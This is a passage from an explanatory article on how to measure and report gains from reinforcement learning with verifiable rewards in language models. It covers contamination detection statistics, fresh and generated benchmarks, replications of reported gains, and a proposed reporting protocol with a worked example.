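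$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For $A$ = 0.70 and $m$ = $n$ = 15, it gives 0.097. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 0.51 to 0.89. The detector could be nearly worthless or quite good.

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty slowly. For the SAT problems, with 50 seen and 50 unseen, Tao and colleagues estimated an interval of 0.56 to 0.76 around Qwen's AUC of 0.67. Estimating an AUC of 0.70 to within 0.05 would take about 210 seen and 210 unseen questions, or seven years of AIME papers for each group. Their six AIME results, on three models, are more convincing together than alone because all were above 0.6. But the results aren't fully independent if the same questions leaked each time.

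### One question or a whole benchmark

Even if the AUC were exactly 0.70, it would say little about a single question. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen questions follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.70 then puts their centres 0.74 standard deviations apart, so the curves mostly overlap. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of unseen questions are flagged, the detector finds only about 18% of the seen ones. How far to trust a flag depends on how common contamination is:

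| Share of audited questions in the RL data | Share of flagged questions that were in it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% |

Nobody should therefore accuse a developer of training on a particular question on the strength of such a score.

Weak evidence from individual questions adds up over a whole benchmark. If all 30 questions of an exam were in the RL data and the auditor compared them with 30 clean ones, the expected difference between the two averages would be about 2.9 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. If only half of the exam had leaked, the expected difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could reasonably explain. With 500 questions in each group, a leak of one question in five would give about 2.3 standard errors.

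The calculation assumes that the two groups would have had the same average score without the leak. In RL-MIA this is reasonable, because the researchers split each exam themselves. An outside auditor who suspects that all of AIME 2024 was in the training data has to compare it with a different exam, which may be harder or easier. Adding questions doesn't solve this problem. If the benchmarks differ by 0.3 standard deviations for reasons other than a leak, a comparison of 500 questions with 500 others will show a difference of almost five standard errors, which the auditor would mistake for strong evidence of a leak.

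Running the same detector on the model from before RL partly solves this problem. If the two groups already differ there, as the problems for LIMR did in difficulty, RL didn't cause the difference. Only a difference that appears or grows after RL is evidence of RL contamination, and even that may just mean RL helped more with one kind of question.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The detectors miss questions the model could already answer reliably before RL, and they perform poorly on questions from its pretraining data. Later RL can also weaken the signs of earlier contamination. If the developers have released their RL problems, searching them for the benchmark questions is far more reliable than any test of the finished model.

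## Designing and reporting a trustworthy evaluation

No detector can reliably show that a finished model is free of contamination, so evaluators look for questions the model can't have seen. There are four common ways to get them:

| Kind of test | What it rules out | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions published after training | copies of the questions in the training data | close relatives of the questions may be older | constant renewal |
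| Privately held questions | copying from the public web | some developers may have access | paying experts to write them |
| Generated problems | memorised answers | the model may have trained on the same generator | narrow range of skills |
| Altered versions of old questions | recall of the original answer | the model may have practised the method | checking every alteration |

### Questions newer than the model

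MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began in 2025 by testing models on mathematics competitions within a few days of each event. Competition organisers write the problems and check that they are original, so the evaluators' main expense is running the models. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports testing more than 50 models on 162 problems for about $2,000.

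Comparing scores on new and old exams can also show which old ones have leaked. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and a preview version of QwQ-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student-run tournament. These results suggest contamination, although developers who used AIME 2024 to choose settings or checkpoints could have produced a similar excess.

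MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks because of saturation (scores close to the maximum) and concerns about contamination. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements based on recent research papers. For one of them, ArXivMath, a language model turns new papers into questions with a single final answer, and a person reviews the questions. Each monthly edition counts towards current scores for three months. The tested models can run code but can't use the internet, where they could find the source papers.

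An edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, plus the cost of running the tested models. The team still had to skip the July 2026 edition because it lacked funds. It made the questions harder in August, but GPT-6.1 Sol already answered 90.4% of the October edition correctly.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which is some evidence against contamination. Scores on ArXivMath also correlated at 0.95 with those on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems written by human experts, which makes a large bias from machine-written questions less likely. But the 28 models in that comparison differ widely in strength, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the test ranks two similar models correctly.

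LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It collects dated problems from three contest sites, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ended. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), the original study found that DeepSeek-Coder models did worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, while their scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, changed much more smoothly. The drop suggests that the models had seen older LeetCode problems, though the newer ones may also have been harder.

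Release dates help guard against contamination only while new problems keep being added. In July 2026, the newest of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 public problems were from April 2025, so the public set had no problems newer than the training data of a model trained on later data. Vals AI runs its own version of the test but no longer uses it for new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) shows a top score of 90.52% on September 1.

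Test questions for a model trained with RLVR must be newer than both its pretraining text and its RL problems. A published cut-off date may cover only the pretraining text. For example, a developer may take a base model whose pretraining data ended in 2024 and train it on problems from 2025.

A new exam can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and for one in that year's HMMT. Most were easy, and the researchers judged that they didn't affect the overall results, but they could still explain a small gain. If RL raises a model's AIME 2025 score by two problems, it is worth checking whether both are among the eight.

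### Private, generated and altered questions

A private test keeps its questions off the public web, but outsiders can't check the questions or the scores. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the test's owners may give access to only some companies. Testing a model also sends the questions to its developer, unless the evaluator runs the model locally. Good questions are expensive to write, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, offered $500,000 in prizes for them.

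Generated problems avoid much of this cost. Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) has more than 100 programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, logic, graph theory and games. Each program has a verifier and adjustable difficulty, and evaluators can use it to produce new problems whenever they need them. As with RandomCalculation, a model can't have memorised the answers to these new problems.

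Reasoning Gym is also a training library. *TRON* (2026), which describes a similar collection of visual problems, cites it as a source of training signal for RL. A model trained on one of its generators may have practised on thousands of problems similar to a test problem, even if it never saw that exact one. Evaluators should therefore find out which generators a developer used, and test on different ones or at a difficulty outside the training range.

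Altered questions change the numbers or wording of questions in an existing benchmark. This catches a model that repeats a stored answer, but Balunovic and colleagues point out that the new version usually needs the same reasoning as the old one. Alterations can also change the difficulty. For example, a MATH-500 question asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. With 2³⁶ the method is the same and the answer is 8. With 2²³ the answer is 1, and the question is easier for a solver who notices that 23 is prime, because there are no other divisors to find.

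Altered questions are most useful alongside the originals. If a model does much better on the originals than on altered versions that are no harder, it probably remembers some answers. If that difference grows during RL, training has probably made the model rely more on recall.

### How much thirty questions can show

A new test can also mislead simply because it is short. If a model gives one response to each of the 30 AIME problems and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

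$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%.

Sampling more responses to each problem helps, but only up to a point. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$, $n$ the number of problems and $k$ the number of responses to each. Then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right]$$

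The first term comes from the choice of problems, since another exam would have had easier or harder ones for this model. The second comes from luck in the individual responses, and only this part shrinks as $k$ grows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on ten of the problems, 50% on ten others and 10% on the remaining ten:

| Responses per problem | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
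| 32 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 6.0 |

An evaluator would need about 120 such problems, or four years of exams, to reduce the error to 3 points, even with unlimited responses per problem. If the model always solved half of the problems and never solved the other half, repeated sampling wouldn't reduce the error at all.

The original MathArena intervals treat four responses to each of 30 problems as 120 independent answers. In this example, that would give a standard error of 4.6 points. The true standard error is 3.5 points for the model's performance on these particular 30 problems and 6.9 points for its performance on problems of this kind. Readers usually care about the second, so the published intervals are probably too narrow for that purpose.

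Comparing two models on the same problems can be more precise, because a hard exam lowers both scores. The precision depends on how the gain is spread across problems. If RL raises the chance of success by 10 points on every problem, the choice of problems adds no error to the gain. If RL turns three of the 30 problems from never solved to always solved, the gain is also 10 points, but its standard error is about 5.5 points.

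For strong models, even fewer of the questions are informative. When Epoch AI sorted competition problems by difficulty, several models scored above 95% at every level except the hardest it considered, where GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. Only four AIME problems were at that level, so the exam can distinguish between models like these almost entirely by those four problems.

### What happened to reported gains under equal conditions

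*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured how much scores change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. On AIME 2024, changing the random seed used for sampling changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

They then tested public models again with the same software and type of processor, and with an extractor that accepts equivalent answers. They averaged AIME scores over ten seeds and MATH-500 scores over three. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 4,096 for models based on Qwen2.5-Math. The researchers chose the best temperature for each model and used a suitable prompt format. These are some of the gains over the starting model, in points:

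| RL-trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
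| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" concludes that RL is prone to overfitting, because gains on AIME 2024 often didn't carry over to AIME 2025. The evidence for this is uneven. FastCuRL gained 2.9 points less on the newer exam, but that difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points from variation between seeds alone. LIMR's gain dropped by almost 11 points, which is much harder to attribute to the seeds. That drop also fits the partial-prompt test, which pointed to contamination for the 2024 exam only. But the base model solved fewer than three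 of the 2025 problems on average, so the newer exam may have been too hard to show LIMR's progress.

The gains on MATH-500 for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are clearly larger than the variation between seeds. They may still be overstated, because they are measured from a base model score of 64.3%, the independent figure that Chandak and colleagues cited. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the base model without a chat template. Starting from 72.2% would cut Oat-Zero's gain from about 15 points to 7, although the two base scores come from different set-ups.

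Five months later, Tu, Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). They used one verifier and one family of prompts, matched the sampling settings and averaged scores over 32 responses per problem. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%, and DeepScaleR scored 38.5% instead of 43.1%. Both scores are within two points of Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, so it is unlikely that either team's set-up was faulty.

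The other scores in Tu and colleagues' comparison changed less. Across all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, eight scores fell and six rose, with an average drop of 2.2 points, or 1.1 without Open-RS3. Some of the original scores used a different metric or sampling method, so Tu and colleagues present the comparison only as evidence that scores depend on how one measures them. The comparison includes only trained models, so it can't show how much their gains over the base models shrank.

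Tu and colleagues also repeated the partial-prompt test, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control. Given 80% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer for 58.0% and a Llama model for 2.8%. On SimpleQA, the Qwen model completed fewer questions exactly than the Llama model (12.5% against 19.9%). Qwen's advantage on MATH-500 therefore doesn't come from a general ability to complete questions.

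### Benchmarks that developers have dropped

Saturation and contamination are different reasons to retire a benchmark. Vals AI gives only saturation as its reason for dropping LiveCodeBench. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a directory page about coding benchmarks, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, because of leaked training data and flawed tests that rewarded shortcuts.

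Developers can still use a benchmark after finding that it overlaps with their training data. NVIDIA published the matches it found with MATH-500, so readers can discount the score. Tu and colleagues recommend using retired benchmarks to test recall. Both approaches are more useful than reporting a score on an old benchmark without explanation.

### A reporting protocol

The following protocol applies to any claim that RLVR has improved a model. It combines these papers' recommendations with the checks for format and contamination.

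1. Choose the benchmarks, the sampling settings and the rule for selecting a checkpoint before looking at any test scores.
2. Try the same prompts on the base model and the trained model, with and without a chat template. Do this on problems outside the test, and use the best prompt for each model.
3. Give both models the same number of attempts and the same length limit. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so comparing its best of eight with another model's single attempt is meaningless.
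4. Score the same responses with the original extractor and a tolerant one, and report the format share. MathArena replaced its rule-based checker with a language model in August 2026 because the rules increasingly needed manual correction. The new judge agreed with the correct labels for 99.65% of earlier responses. Such a judge is safer in testing than as a reward, provided that the tested model hasn't trained against it.
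5. Ask for the same answers in a format that training didn't reward, such as a JSON field, and report both compliance and accuracy.
6. Report how many training problems match each benchmark, and by which rule. Run the partial-prompt test on the base model, and include at least one test that is newer than all the training data.
7. Repeat the experiment with a second model family, as Wu and colleagues recommend, and with several training runs. For small benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten sampling seeds. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three, which is too few for an AIME exam. Neither replaces repeated training, because sampling again from one trained model doesn't show how much another run would differ.
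8. Report how many questions each model left unanswered. In a test of factual knowledge by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no answer to 2,492 questions and an RL-trained model of the same size to 63. Accuracy on the questions that both attempted was about 17% for each. A model trained by SFT left only 76 unanswered, so this change isn't specific to RL.
9. Publish every response, along with the prompts and code. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena* page, for example, lists 1,734 questions with individual responses. Other people can then apply a new extractor or leave out leaked questions without running the models again.

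Steps 3 to 6 and step 8 mostly require generating extra model responses and doing some reading. The second model family and the repeated training runs are much more expensive. A small team that can't afford them can still publish its result, but should limit the claim to the model it trained.

### From a headline gain to a defensible claim

Suppose a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 mathematics problems and reports that its MATH-500 score rose from 50% to 78%. The team used the default prompt and an extractor that reads only boxed answers. These numbers are invented.

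The team now follows the protocol. Another prompt raises the base model's score to 62% but doesn't change the trained model's. A tolerant extractor then finds correct answers outside the answer box, mostly in the base model's responses. Next, the team searches the RL problems, finds copies or paraphrases of 40 test questions, and leaves those questions out. Finally, it tests both models on 200 competition questions published after it collected its training data.

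| Evaluation | Base model | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 as announced | 50.0% | 78.0% | 28.0 |
| Best prompt for each model | 62.0% | 78.0% | 16.0 |
| Tolerant extractor as well | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.0 |
| Without the 40 matching questions | 67.4% | 77.6% | 10.2 |
| 200 new questions | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.0 |

The prompt accounts for 12 points of the 28-point gain. The tolerant extractor removes 5 of the remaining 16, so answer format accounts for 31% of them. Leaving out the matching questions hardly changes the gain, but this check covers only contamination in the RL data. In the partial-prompt test, the base model completes 45% of the MATH-500 questions and 1% of the new ones, so recall from pretraining may explain part of the 10.2-point gain.

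The new questions are harder, and the same improvement in skill can add fewer points on a harder test, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between 10.2 and 5.0 to memorisation.

The 5.0-point gain is also uncertain. After RL, the model solved 22 new questions that the base model had missed and missed 12 that the base model had solved. These 34 questions give a standard error of about √34/200, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7, so the team can't rule out that RL made no difference on new problems.

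The last two checks limit the claim further. When the prompt asks for a JSON field, the base model complies 92% of the time and the trained model complies 61% of the time. The same training raises the score of a model from another family by only one point on the new questions, which is well within the error.

The team can claim that the trained model correctly answers 78% of MATH-500 in boxed format, 16 points more than the base model with a good prompt. About 10 points of that gain remain after allowing for format and for overlap with the RL data, though the base model had probably seen many of the questions in pretraining. On new problems, the team can report an estimated gain of 5 points, but the true gain might be zero. It can't claim that the method improves mathematical reasoning in general. It should also tell users who need answers in JSON that training made the model worse at giving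 them.
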